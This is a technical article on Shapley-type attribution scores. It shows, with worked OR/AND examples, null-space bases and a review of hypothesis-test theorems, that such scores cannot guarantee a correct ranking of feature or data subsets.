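# Why Shapley-type attribution scores cannot guarantee a correct ranking of feature subsets

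## Utility functions, coalitions and attribution scores

Attribution scores are numbers that divide the credit for a joint result among the things that produced it. In machine learning, the result might be a model's prediction, with input features such as a person's age and education as the contributors. The result might also be a trained model's accuracy, with the training examples as the contributors. Many of these scores come from cooperative game theory, the study of players who produce something together. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

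People often use the scores to compare groups as well as to divide credit. They keep the features with the highest scores, discard the training data with the lowest, or add up the scores of two groups to judge which group is better. Whether the scores can support such rankings depends on how much information about groups remains when one number per player replaces one number per group.

### Players, coalitions and utility

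The players are numbered 1 to n. A coalition is any subset S of them, including the empty coalition ∅ and the full coalition N. There are 2^n coalitions, so twenty players form more than a million. A utility function U gives every coalition a number U(S), which represents what the members of S achieve without the others. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in utility when i joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). It usually depends on which players are already in S. For example, a person's postcode may change an income prediction a lot when the model has no other information, but very little when it also has the person's occupation.

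The theory does not restrict what U measures, so the same formulas serve quite different purposes.

In feature attribution, the players are the features of a single input. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method in which U(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. The other features are treated as missing, and there are several ways to fill them in. For images, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) take pixels or image regions as players in *Seeing Through Distractions*, mask everything outside S, and use the model's raw score for one class, such as "cat", as the utility. The utility can also be the model's error on one example, its error over a whole dataset, or the variance of its output, as in some of the methods that Gevaert and Saeys (2024) bring under one framework in *Unifying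 Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*.

Data valuation treats the training examples as the players. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines U(S) as the performance of a model trained only on S. In one experiment, the players were 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large health database, and the model was a logistic regression that predicted breast cancer. Computing each value of U requires a training run. A patient's score is specific to the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other patients in the dataset, because changing any of these changes U.

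Context attribution scores parts of the text that a language model reads before it answers. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats the sentences of that text as players. U(S) is the probability that the model would produce its original response if the context held only the sentences in S. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley scores to shorten the text. A small neural network estimates how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question, and the method keeps the highest-scoring sentences.

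### The Shapley value

Suppose the players join one at a time, in a random order, with every order equally likely. The Shapley value of player i is the average of i's marginal contributions to the players who came before. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! have exactly the members of S ahead of i, where |S| is the size of S. This gives the usual formula:

φᵢ(U) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

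The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The n scores together form the score vector φ(U).

A function of three features is small enough to work through completely. Let U(S) be 2/3 if S contains feature 1 or feature 2 (or both), plus 1/3 if S contains feature 3. This "OR function" appears, with training data as the players, in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. In their illustration, a validation set draws equally on three sources, A, B and C. Client 1's training data cover A and B, client 2's cover the same two sources, and client 3's cover only C. A model trained on client 1's data is right two-thirds of the time, and client 2's data then adds nothing. The utilities are:

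- U(∅) = 0
- U({1}) = U({2}) = U({1,2}) = 2/3
- U({3}) = 1/3
- U({1,3}) = U({2,3}) = U({1,2,3}) = 1

Three features can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

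Feature 1 adds 2/3 when it precedes feature 2, which happens in half the orders, and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is 1/3. The Shapley formula gives the same result. Its weights for ∅, {2}, {3} and {2,3} are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and feature 1's marginal contributions to them are 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 0, so the score is 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. The score vector for all three features is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

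This calculation soon becomes impossible as n grows. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that direct evaluation can require the utility of all 2^n coalitions. One example in the ContextCite paper has 98 sentences, and so about 3 × 10^29 coalitions. In practice people estimate the scores, often by sampling random orders and averaging the marginal contributions. The estimation error is separate from the ranking problem, and Wang and colleagues set it aside by assuming the exact scores are available.

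### The four axioms

The Shapley value owes much of its standing to a uniqueness theorem: it is the only attribution value that satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the gain of the full coalition over the empty one, Σ φᵢ(U) = U(N) − U(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who are interchangeable in every coalition have equal scores. If U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(U) = φⱼ(U).
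- Null player: a player who never changes the utility scores zero. If U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S) for every S, then φᵢ(U) = 0.
- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of utility functions are the same weighted sum of their scores, φ(cU + U′) = cφ(U) + φ(U′) for any number c.

Efficiency follows from treating the players as joining in order. Along any one order, the marginal contributions add up to U(N) − U(∅), because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Averaging over orders preserves this total.

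According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself used only three axioms. They included a stronger form of efficiency, which requires the scores within a group T to add up to U(T) whenever players outside T never affect the utility. This implies the null player axiom. If player i never affects the utility, the condition holds both for N and for N without i. The two totals are then equal, so i's score, which is the difference between them, is zero.

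Symmetry requires interchangeable features to have equal scores, but features with equal scores need not be interchangeable. In the OR function, features 1 and 2 are interchangeable and so have equal scores. Feature 3 has the same score, although it adds 1/3 to every coalition it joins, while features 1 and 2 duplicate each other.

Linearity is the most important axiom for ranking, and it is less obviously justified than the others. Ghorbani and Zou defend it with an example from data valuation. A model's performance on a test set is usually a sum over the test points, so a training example's value for the whole set should be the sum of its values for the single points. In their Harvard lecture notes, *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) find symmetry and the null player axiom easy to justify but additivity (linearity without the factor c) "a bit harder to argue for", and note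 that a reasonable rule might well violate it.

### Semivalues

Efficiency is important when the scores are used to divide a sum of money, but it matters less when they are used only for ranking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that many regard it as redundant for ranking. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) worked out which attribution values remain when efficiency is dropped. They kept linearity and symmetry and added two mild requirements. First, if adding players never lowers the utility, no score can be negative. Second, if the utility function is additive, each player's score must equal its weight. An additive utility function has the form U(S) = b + Σ xᵢ, where b is a constant and the sum is over the fixed weights xᵢ of the members i of S.

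The values that meet these conditions are the semivalues. For a fixed number of players, each one has the form

φᵢ(U) = w₀m₀ + w₁m₁ + … + wₙ₋₁mₙ₋₁

where mₖ is player i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of size k, and the weights wₖ are non-negative and sum to 1. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, 1/n, and it is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. The Banzhaf value gives every individual coalition the same weight, so sizes with more coalitions count for more. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size: a player's score is U(N) − U(N without i), the loss from removing that player alone.

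The table compares the three on the OR function and on a voting example from Acharya and de Raaij. In the vote, party 1 has two votes, parties 2 and 3 have one each, and a bill needs three votes to pass. U(S) is 1 if the parties in S can pass the bill and 0 otherwise.

| Attribution value | Weights for sizes 0, 1, 2 | Scores, OR function | Scores, voting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
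| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 |

The Banzhaf scores in the voting example add up to 5/4, although the full coalition is worth 1. The gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf weights widens as n grows, because when n is large, nearly all coalitions contain about half the players. Very small and very large coalitions therefore contribute little to the Banzhaf value.

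Leave-one-out requires the least computation of the three, with n + 1 utilities to compute, but it fails when features are redundant. In the OR function it gives features 1 and 2 a score of zero because each can replace the other, yet removing both reduces the utility by two-thirds. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in text, where leave-one-out gave near-zero scores to duplicated sentences. When Ghorbani and Zou used scores to find mislabelled training examples, leave-one-out did reasonably well with a logistic regression, but with their two other models it did about as well as checking examples at random.

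### Counting unknowns and equations

Every semivalue is a linear operator, which means it turns one list of numbers into another by taking fixed weighted sums. For example, one linear operator takes two numbers, a and b, and returns a + b. Its rank, the number of independent equations it supplies, is 1. Its null space, the set of inputs it turns into zero, consists of all pairs (t, −t) and has one dimension. For any linear operator on finite lists, the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of unknowns, here 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who knows only that a + b = 10 cannot tell which number is larger.

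With the Shapley value, the unknowns are the utilities. Adding a constant to U changes no marginal contribution, so one can set U(∅) = 0. That leaves 2^n − 1 unknowns, the dimension that *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives for the space of all such functions. For three features there are seven, and the first score supplies this equation:

φ₁ = ⅓ U({1}) + ⅙ [U({1,2}) − U({2})] + ⅙ [U({1,3}) − U({3})] + ⅓ [U({1,2,3}) − U({2,3})]

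Features 2 and 3 give one equation each. The three equations are linearly independent, because any three numbers are the scores of the additive utility function with those numbers as weights. The rank is therefore 3, and the null space has 7 − 3 = 4 dimensions. For n features, the rank is n and the null space has 2^n − 1 − n dimensions, or one more if U(∅) is left free. That makes 1,013 dimensions for ten features and 1,048,555 for twenty. Adding any member of the null space to U leaves every score unchanged, so many utility functions share each score vector.

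### Three ranking questions

Users put at least three different questions to a score vector, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The comparison question is which of two given coalitions, S and T, has the higher utility. Wang and colleagues give the example of a buyer choosing between two data sources to add to an existing dataset. The usual rule is to sum the scores in each coalition and prefer the larger total. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test this rule for context attribution. They delete random sets of sentences, sum the scores of the remaining sentences, and measure how well the ranking by these sums matches the ranking by the actual probabilities of the response.

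The selection question is which coalition of size k has the highest utility. It arises when a budget limits the number of training examples or sentences, and the usual rule is to take the k players with the highest scores. Answering it without scores would require evaluating every coalition of that size. The reverse question is which k players' removal would lower utility the most. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measure this, as the drop in the log-probability of the response after they delete the k top-scoring sentences.

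The ordering question is how to order the players so that utility stays high as each one is added. Li and colleagues measure the quality of an order by its inclusion AUC (area under the curve), the sum of the utilities of the first player, the first two players, and so on up to all n. The usual rule is to add players from the highest score to the lowest. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, added patients to a training set in order of estimated value and retrained the model as they went.

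Selecting the best subset of each size can conflict with ranking the features in a single order. Suppose feature 3 is moderately useful alone, while features 1 and 2 are useless alone but very useful together. The best single feature is then 3 and the best pair is {1,2}, so no order of adding features one at a time produces both.

For an additive utility function with known weights, all three rules give correct answers, because a coalition's utility is then a constant plus the sum of its scores. The OR function is not additive. {1,3} has utility 1 and {1,2} has utility 2/3, but the summed scores are 2/3 for both. The best pairs are {1,3} and {2,3}, but the selection rule cannot distinguish them from {1,2} because all three features have equal scores. The best orders are (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1), each with an inclusion AUC of 8/3, compared with 7/3 for the other four, but the equal scores give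 no basis for choosing among the six.

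## The null space of the Shapley value and the comparisons it can reverse

The OR function's three features have equal scores, so the scores cannot determine whether {1,2} or {1,3} has the higher utility. {1,3} has the higher utility here, but another utility function with the same three scores reverses the order. Because the Shapley value is linear, the difference between two functions with the same scores has a score of zero for every feature, so it belongs to the null space of the Shapley value. Long before the Shapley value was applied to machine learning, Kleinberg and Weiss (1985) studied this null space in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* in order to recognise equivalent games, which they defined as games with the same Shapley value.

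We assume from here on that U(∅) = 0, so the null space has 2^n − 1 − n dimensions. The table lists this number beside the number of pairs of coalitions that someone might want to compare.

| Players | Free utilities | Scores | Dimensions of the null space | Pairs of coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,013 | 523,776 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,048,555 | 549,755,289,600 |

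Which comparisons the null space can reverse depends on the functions it contains, not just on its size. If every function in it gave S and T the same utility, adding one to the utility function could never change their order, however large the null space was.

### A basis for the null space

A basis is a list of functions from which one can build every member of a space, each in exactly one way, by taking weighted sums. Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo (2016), in *A new basis and the Shapley value*, found a simple one. For each group G of at least two players, let U_G(S) = 1 if S contains exactly one member of G, and U_G(S) = 0 otherwise. They call these functions commander games. With three features there are four of them, where U₁₂ is short for the function with G = {1,2}:

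| Coalition | U₁₂ | U₁₃ | U₂₃ | U₁₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the axioms imply that the scores of U_G are all zero. A player outside G never changes how many members of G are present, so its score is zero by the null player axiom. Any two members of G are interchangeable, so by symmetry all members of G have the same score. By efficiency, the scores of all players add up to U_G(N) − U_G(∅). This total is zero because the empty coalition contains no member of G and the full coalition contains at least two, so both utilities are 0. The members of G therefore have equal scores that add up to zero, so each score is zero.

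The Shapley formula also gives feature 1 a value of zero in U₁₂. Adding feature 1 changes the value of ∅ by 1, of {2} by −1, of {3} by 1 and of {2,3} by −1. With the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these four contributions cancel.

There are 2^n − 1 − n groups with at least two members, which is also the dimension of the null space. The functions U_G therefore form a basis if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose some weighted sum of them is zero on every coalition although not all its weights are zero. Let G be a largest group with a non-zero weight. We add the weighted sum's values on the subsets of G with an even number of members and subtract its values on the rest. For any other group H in the sum, some player j belongs to G but not to H. Adding j to a coalition leaves U_H unchanged and reverses the sign, so the contributions of U_H cancel in pairs. Only the contribution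 of U_G remains. U_G equals 1 on the |G| single-player subsets of G, which all have a negative sign, so the total is −|G| times its weight. This is non-zero, which contradicts the assumption.

A useful formula follows. As Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games*, set out, every utility function has exactly one expression of the form

U(S) = Σ φᵢ + Σ d_G U_G(S)

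where the first sum runs over the members i of S and the second over all groups G of two or more players. The first sum is the total that the usual ranking rule computes. The second is the error of that rule. The coefficients d_G can be any numbers at all, and the scores place no restriction on them.

The functions U_G are one choice among several. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, use functions that equal −1/|G| when all but one of the members of G are present, and 0 otherwise. These also have zero scores, because the same three axioms give zero scores to any function that depends only on the number of members of G present and has the same value for none as for all. If a vote passes only when everyone in G agrees, each member has a veto, and the function gives the average difference between that vote and one in which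 a randomly chosen member has lost the veto. Béal, Manea and colleagues later surveyed several bases, each giving its own description of the utility functions that share a score vector.

Béal and colleagues also proved that the null space and the Shapley value determine each other, so the null space can't be shrunk without changing the attribution value. Suppose an attribution value gives the players of an additive utility function their own weights, and its scores never change when a multiple of one of the veto functions is added. Removing the null-space part of U then leaves the scores unchanged. What remains is the additive function whose weights are the Shapley values, so the attribution value must be the Shapley value.

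### Reversing a comparison

For the OR function, all scores are 1/3, so the first sum in the formula is |S|/3. Subtracting this from OR(S) leaves 1/3 for {1}, {2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and zero for the other coalitions. This remainder is ⅓U₁₂, so OR(S) = |S|/3 + ⅓U₁₂(S).

Subtracting ⅔U₁₂ reverses the sign of the last term and gives |S|/3 − ⅓U₁₂(S). This is the "AND function", whose utility is 2/3 if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 1/3 if feature 3 is present.

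| Coalition | OR | ⅔U₁₂ | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| {2} | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {1,2} | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores of the AND function are again (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Feature 1 adds 2/3 when it joins after feature 2 and nothing when it joins before, the reverse of what it does in the OR function, but its average over all orders is the same. The subset {1,2} has utility 2/3 under both functions, while {1,3} has utility 1 under OR and 1/3 under AND, so the ranking of the two subsets reverses.

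In the story of the three clients, OR describes the case where clients 1 and 2 hold duplicate training data. AND describes the case where client 1 holds the images and client 2 holds the matching labels, so neither can train a model without the other's data. A buyer who already has client 1's data should buy from client 3 in the first case and from client 2 in the second, even though the score vector is the same in both.

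Both functions are monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the utility, and both stay between 0 and 1, as an accuracy must. They are the two ends of the family |S|/3 + c·U₁₂(S), which is monotone for every c from −1/3 to 1/3. Features 1 and 2 overlap when c is positive and depend on each other when it is negative. The utility of {1,3} exceeds that of {1,2} by c, but the scores do not depend on c. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with OR and the function at c = 0, where each client holds one of the three sources and {1,2} and {1,3} tie. At c = −1/3, the order is fully reversed, and {1,2} has the higher utility.

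The same construction works when the scores differ, which answers the objection that three equal scores would mislead nobody because they give no reason to prefer any feature. Suppose feature 1 is always worth 3, whatever else is present. In one case, features 2 and 3 are duplicates, and having either or both is worth 4. In the other, they are worth 4 together and nothing separately. The difference between the two utility functions is 4U₂₃, and both have the scores (3, 2, 2).

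| Coalition | Sum of scores | Utility, 2 and 3 duplicates | Utility, 2 and 3 useful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {2} | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| {3} | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| {1,3} | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The usual rule picks feature 1 as the best single feature. This is right if features 2 and 3 are useful only together, but wrong if they are duplicates, which split the credit for what either could supply alone. For pairs, the rule picks {1,2} or {1,3}. Either is right if 2 and 3 are duplicates, but if they are useful only together, the best pair is {2,3}. Any rule that chooses a single feature or a pair from the scores (3, 2, 2) alone will be wrong for one of the two utility functions.

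### A test for recoverable comparisons

A comparison of S and T is recoverable if the score vector fixes their order for every utility function. There is an exact test for this: the comparison is recoverable only if U(S) − U(T) is a linear combination of the scores, that is, only if there are fixed numbers c₁ to cₙ such that

U(S) − U(T) = c₁φ₁(U) + … + cₙφₙ(U) for every U.

If such numbers exist, the scores determine the difference in utility and hence the order. Suppose they do not exist. A standard result in linear algebra then guarantees a function K in the null space with K(S) ≠ K(T). For any number t, the function U + tK has the same scores as U, but the difference between S and T is now

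[U(S) − U(T)] + t[K(S) − K(T)].

We can make this positive, negative or zero by choosing t. So when the theory allows any utility function, the scores either fix the exact difference between S and T or are compatible with any difference.

For the Shapley value, a comparison of S and T is recoverable exactly when every U_G in the basis gives the two coalitions the same utility. The comparison is not recoverable if, for some group G, one coalition contains exactly one member of G and the other contains none or more than one. For example, the comparison of {1,2} and {1,3} is not recoverable because {1,2} contains both members of the group G = {1,2}, while {1,3} contains only one.

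By efficiency, the Shapley scores sum to U(N) − U(∅), so they determine the order of the full and empty coalitions for every n. With three or more players, they do not determine the order of any other pair of distinct coalitions.

The first case compares ∅ or N with a coalition S that is neither. Choose a player i in S and a player j outside it, and let G = {i,j}. S contains one member of G, while ∅ contains none and N contains both, so the comparison fails.

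Now suppose that neither S nor T is ∅ or N. Since they differ, some player i belongs to exactly one of them. Let S be the coalition that contains i. If another player j belongs to both coalitions, then S contains both members of {i,j} and T contains one. If j belongs to neither, S contains one member and T contains none. In both cases the group {i,j} rules out the comparison. Otherwise, every player belongs to exactly one of the two coalitions. With at least three players, one coalition has at least two members. Let G consist of two players from that coalition and one from the other. The coalitions then contain different numbers of members of G, so G rules out the comparison.

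The last step needs a third player, and with only two players there is an exception. The only group is {1,2}, and both {1} and {2} contain exactly one of its members. The comparison therefore passes, and the scores confirm it:

φ₁ − φ₂ = ½[U({1}) + U({1,2}) − U({2})] − ½[U({2}) + U({1,2}) − U({1})] = U({1}) − U({2}).

In a two-player game, the player with the higher Shapley value also has the higher value on its own. This can fail with three players, as the duplicate features above show.

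The Shapley value thus fixes the order of only one pair of coalitions, the full set and the empty set, whether there are three players (28 pairs) or twenty (549,755,289,600 pairs). This is of little practical use, because those two sets can be compared without any scores by computing their utilities.

Requiring the utility function to be monotone does not exclude these failures. Monotonicity settles the comparison when one coalition contains the other, because the larger one is then at least as good. But with three or more players, if neither coalition contains the other, two monotone functions can have the same scores and order the coalitions in opposite ways. Some choice of positive player weights gives the two coalitions the same total, so the additive function with these weights ties them. Some function K in the null space separates them. Because every marginal contribution of the additive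 function is positive, adding or subtracting a small enough multiple of K keeps it monotone. The two resulting functions have the same scores but opposite orderings of the two coalitions. OR and AND are an example, with |S|/3 as the additive function and ⅓U₁₂ as the change.

### Leave-one-out and the other semivalues

Every attribution value has its own null space, so the test can give different answers for different values. Each leave-one-out score, U(N) − U(N without i), is itself a difference between two utilities, so the value recovers the comparison of N with every coalition that lacks one player. Subtracting one score from another gives

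φⱼ(U) − φᵢ(U) = U(N without i) − U(N without j),

so it also recovers the comparison of any two coalitions that each lack one player. No others pass, because no other coalitions occur in the scores. That makes n(n + 1)/2 recoverable comparisons, which is 6 for three players and 210 for twenty.

The comparison between {1,2} and {1,3} is one of the six. The leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 1/3) for the OR function and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) for the AND function. Under OR, removing feature 3 lowers the value more than removing feature 2, so {1,3} is better than {1,2}. Under AND, removing feature 2 lowers it more, so {1,2} is better. Leave-one-out therefore ranks this pair correctly in both cases, which the Shapley value cannot do, although leave-one-out performs poorly at many other tasks. Its scores contain no information about smaller coalitions, so with twenty features they cannot help anyone choose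 the best five.

Leave-one-out can do this because it ignores all coalition sizes but the largest. Semivalues that give some weight to every size behave quite differently when there are at least three players. Suppose, following the notation of Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, that a semivalue gives weight pₖ to each individual coalition of size k. In the combination c₁φ₁ + … + cₙφₙ, the utility of a coalition R with r members has the coefficient

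pᵣ₋₁ × (sum of cᵢ over members of R) − pᵣ × (sum of cᵢ over everyone else).

The first part comes from each feature in R joining the rest of R, and the second comes from features outside R joining R. The empty set ∅ has only the second part, and the full set N has only the first. To recover a comparison, the combination must contain exactly two utilities, one with coefficient 1 and one with coefficient −1.

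If the cᵢ add up to zero but are not all zero, at least two of them, say cᵢ and cⱼ, are non-zero. Then {i}, {j}, N without i, and N without j all have non-zero coefficients, which is too many for a comparison between two coalitions. If the cᵢ do not add up to zero, N and ∅ both have non-zero coefficients, so the comparison must be between them and all other coefficients must be zero. The coefficients of the single-player coalitions are zero only if all the cᵢ are equal, so U(N) − U(∅) is a fixed multiple of the sum of the scores. The multiple is 1, because every semivalue returns the weights themselves on additive utility functions. The semivalue therefore satisfies efficiency, and the Shapley value is the only semivalue that does.

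The Banzhaf value therefore recovers no comparison when there are three or more players. It also fails to distinguish OR from AND, since both have Banzhaf scores of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Computing several semivalues adds information. For example, OR and AND have different leave-one-out scores. But Amer, Derks and Giménez showed in *On cooperative games, inseparable by semivalues* that with four or more players, some different utility functions have the same scores under every semivalue.

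### The comparison as a hypothesis test

Wang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to discuss the null space in data valuation. They wanted to explain why selecting training data by Shapley value works well in some experiments and no better than random selection in others. They treat the comparison of two datasets as a statistical test, an approach they adapted from Bilodeau and colleagues' work on feature attribution.

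For two coalitions S₁ and S₂, the null hypothesis is that U(S₁) ≥ U(S₂), and the alternative is that U(S₁) < U(S₂). A practitioner has only the score vector, so a test is any function h that maps that vector to a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The common practice of adding up each coalition's scores is one such test. It rejects with probability 1 if S₁ has the smaller total, and with probability 0 otherwise.

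Two numbers measure how good a test is. The true-negative rate is the test's lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis over all utility functions for which it is true. The true-positive rate is the test's lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis over all utility functions for which it is false. The two rates sum to 2 for a perfect test and to 1 for a test that decides by tossing a fair coin.

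Theorem 2 of their paper states that for any test based on Shapley values, the true-positive and true-negative rates sum to at most 1. It follows from Theorem 3, which states that for any score vector s and any pair of datasets, there are two utility functions with the scores s, one that satisfies the null hypothesis and one that violates it. Because both functions have the same scores, the test rejects with the same probability, h(s), in both cases. The true-negative rate is therefore at most 1 − h(s) and the true-positive rate is at most h(s), so their sum is at most 1.

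Theorem 3 supports a stronger conclusion than Wang and colleagues draw. Every score vector can occur both when the null hypothesis is true and when it is false. The true-negative rate is therefore 1 minus the highest value of h, and the true-positive rate is the lowest value of h (or the limits h approaches, if it never reaches them). The two rates add up to 1 only if h is constant, so that the test ignores the scores. The summing rule does as badly as possible on both rates. In the example with scores (3, 2, 2), it does not reject the hypothesis that feature 1 alone is at least as good as feature 2 alone. If features 2 and 3 are duplicates, that hypothesis is false, so the true-positive rate is 0. Swapping the roles of features 1 and 2 gives a case in which the rule rejects a true hypothesis, so the true-negative rate is also 0.

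The criterion is demanding because both rates describe the worst possible utility function, so a single bad case is enough to bring a rate down to zero. A coin flip does well by this measure because its chance of being right is the same for every utility function. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that the scores alone cannot guarantee a correct ranking, not that the summing rule errs half the time on real datasets.

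#### Which pairs of datasets the theorems cover

In the main text of the paper, Theorem 3 applies to "any dataset pair", which is too broad because N and ∅ are a counterexample. If the scores sum to a positive number, efficiency implies that U(N) > U(∅) for every utility function with those scores. A test that rejects U(N) ≥ U(∅) exactly when the sum is negative is always right, so its two rates add up to 2.

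The appendix restates both theorems for two different coalitions, neither of which is ∅ or N. This excludes the counterexample, but it also excludes comparisons that the scores cannot settle, such as N with {1} or {1} with ∅. With three players, there are 12 of these. The restated theorems also fail for two players, because the scores then fix the order of {1} and {2}. The correct condition is that there are at least three players and the two coalitions are different and are not the pair N and ∅.

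The proof in the appendix, which uses the functions U_G, has a small gap, but its conclusion holds. The proof relies on a group of which S₁ contains exactly one member and S₂ does not, so that a large positive coefficient raises U(S₁) above U(S₂). With three players, S₁ = {1,2} and S₂ = {3}, no group of two or more meets this condition. But S₂ contains exactly one member of {1,2,3} and S₁ does not, so a large negative coefficient for that group puts U(S₁) above U(S₂).

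The extension to other semivalues has a more serious problem. It covers all semivalues that satisfy what Wang and colleagues call the inverse Pascal triangle condition. Under this condition, the weight of a coalition of a given size among t − 1 players equals the sum of the weights for that size and the next size up among t players. They note that the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out all satisfy it. They state that for each of these values, the same scores are consistent with either ranking of any two different coalitions, provided neither is ∅ or N.

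The extension is false for leave-one-out. N without i and N without j are neither empty nor full, yet the scores fix their order. The error is in the step of the proof that treats it as clear that some function in the basis of the null space takes different values on the two coalitions. That basis consists of functions that equal 1 on a single coalition with at most n − 2 members and 0 elsewhere, plus one function that equals 1 on N and on every coalition that lacks exactly one player. Each of these functions gives N without i and N without j the same utility, so no combination of them can change the difference between the two. For the Banzhaf value, the extension is correct with three or more players, and excluding ∅ and N is unnecessary.

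#### Bounded utilities and other information

Wang and colleagues assume that the utility U lies between 0 and 1, as accuracy does, but the proof of Theorem 3 makes coefficients as large as necessary, which can take U far outside that range. Theorem 2 still holds within the range. This can be shown by starting from a function that equals ½ on every non-empty coalition, then adding or subtracting a small multiple of a null-space function that separates S₁ from S₂. For three or more players, this works for any two different non-empty coalitions.

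Theorem 3 holds only in part when utilities are bounded, because some score vectors then determine every utility. Suppose three features have the scores (1, 0, 0) and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. No marginal contribution can exceed 1, so feature 1 can average 1 only if it adds exactly 1 to every coalition. Each coalition with feature 1 then has utility 1 and each coalition without it has utility 0, so the scores determine every comparison in this extreme case. The bounded version still rules out a method that is reliable for all score vectors, which is what a user needs before seeing the scores.

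The theorems also assume that the practitioner has only the scores. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that for some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, one can compute exact Shapley values without evaluating U on any coalition. The assumption is less realistic when people estimate the scores by sampling, because they have already computed many utilities, which contain information that the averages lose. A buyer choosing between two specific datasets can also train a model on each and compare them. The theorems matter most for selection, where there are too many candidates to compare directly and the scores are meant to replace that comparison.

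Li and colleagues observe that the negative results about Shapley-based ranking, including Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2 and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about trained models, all rely on the null space that linearity creates.

The main reply is that real utility functions are not arbitrary. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, agree that no formula can recover every utility function from its Shapley values. But they argue that this negative conclusion does not necessarily carry over to machine learning, where a dataset and a model generate the utility function, and they point to tasks on which selection by Shapley value consistently does well. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that the scores select correctly for certain classes of utility functions. The reply has force because a worst-case theorem cannot show how often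 real cases are bad, but it does not restore a general guarantee. When Tian and colleagues examined validation accuracy, the utility most often used for data selection, they found that training sets with the same total score could have a range of accuracies. They trace this to the different roles that training examples play. Two examples with equal scores may help with the same part of the data or with different parts, and only in the second case is it worth having both.

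## How the best order of features can change while the scores stay fixed

Li and colleagues prove that with three or more players, utility functions with the same Shapley values can have different best orders. This is less obvious than the null space's effect on single comparisons, because a ranking of all the players passes through n coalitions, and errors in single comparisons might be too small to matter or might cancel over the whole order. Their proof also supports a stronger result than they state, which is that with four or more players, any order can be the only best one, whatever the scores are.

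### The inclusion AUC

In symbols, if S_k is the coalition of the first k players in an order π, the inclusion AUC is

AUC(π; U) = U(S₁) + U(S₂) + … + U(Sₙ).

The measure comes from image classification. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko add pixels to an image, starting with the most important, and measure how fast the probability of the class rises. They call this the insertion metric. Some versions divide the sum by n or include the empty coalition, but neither choice affects which order is best.

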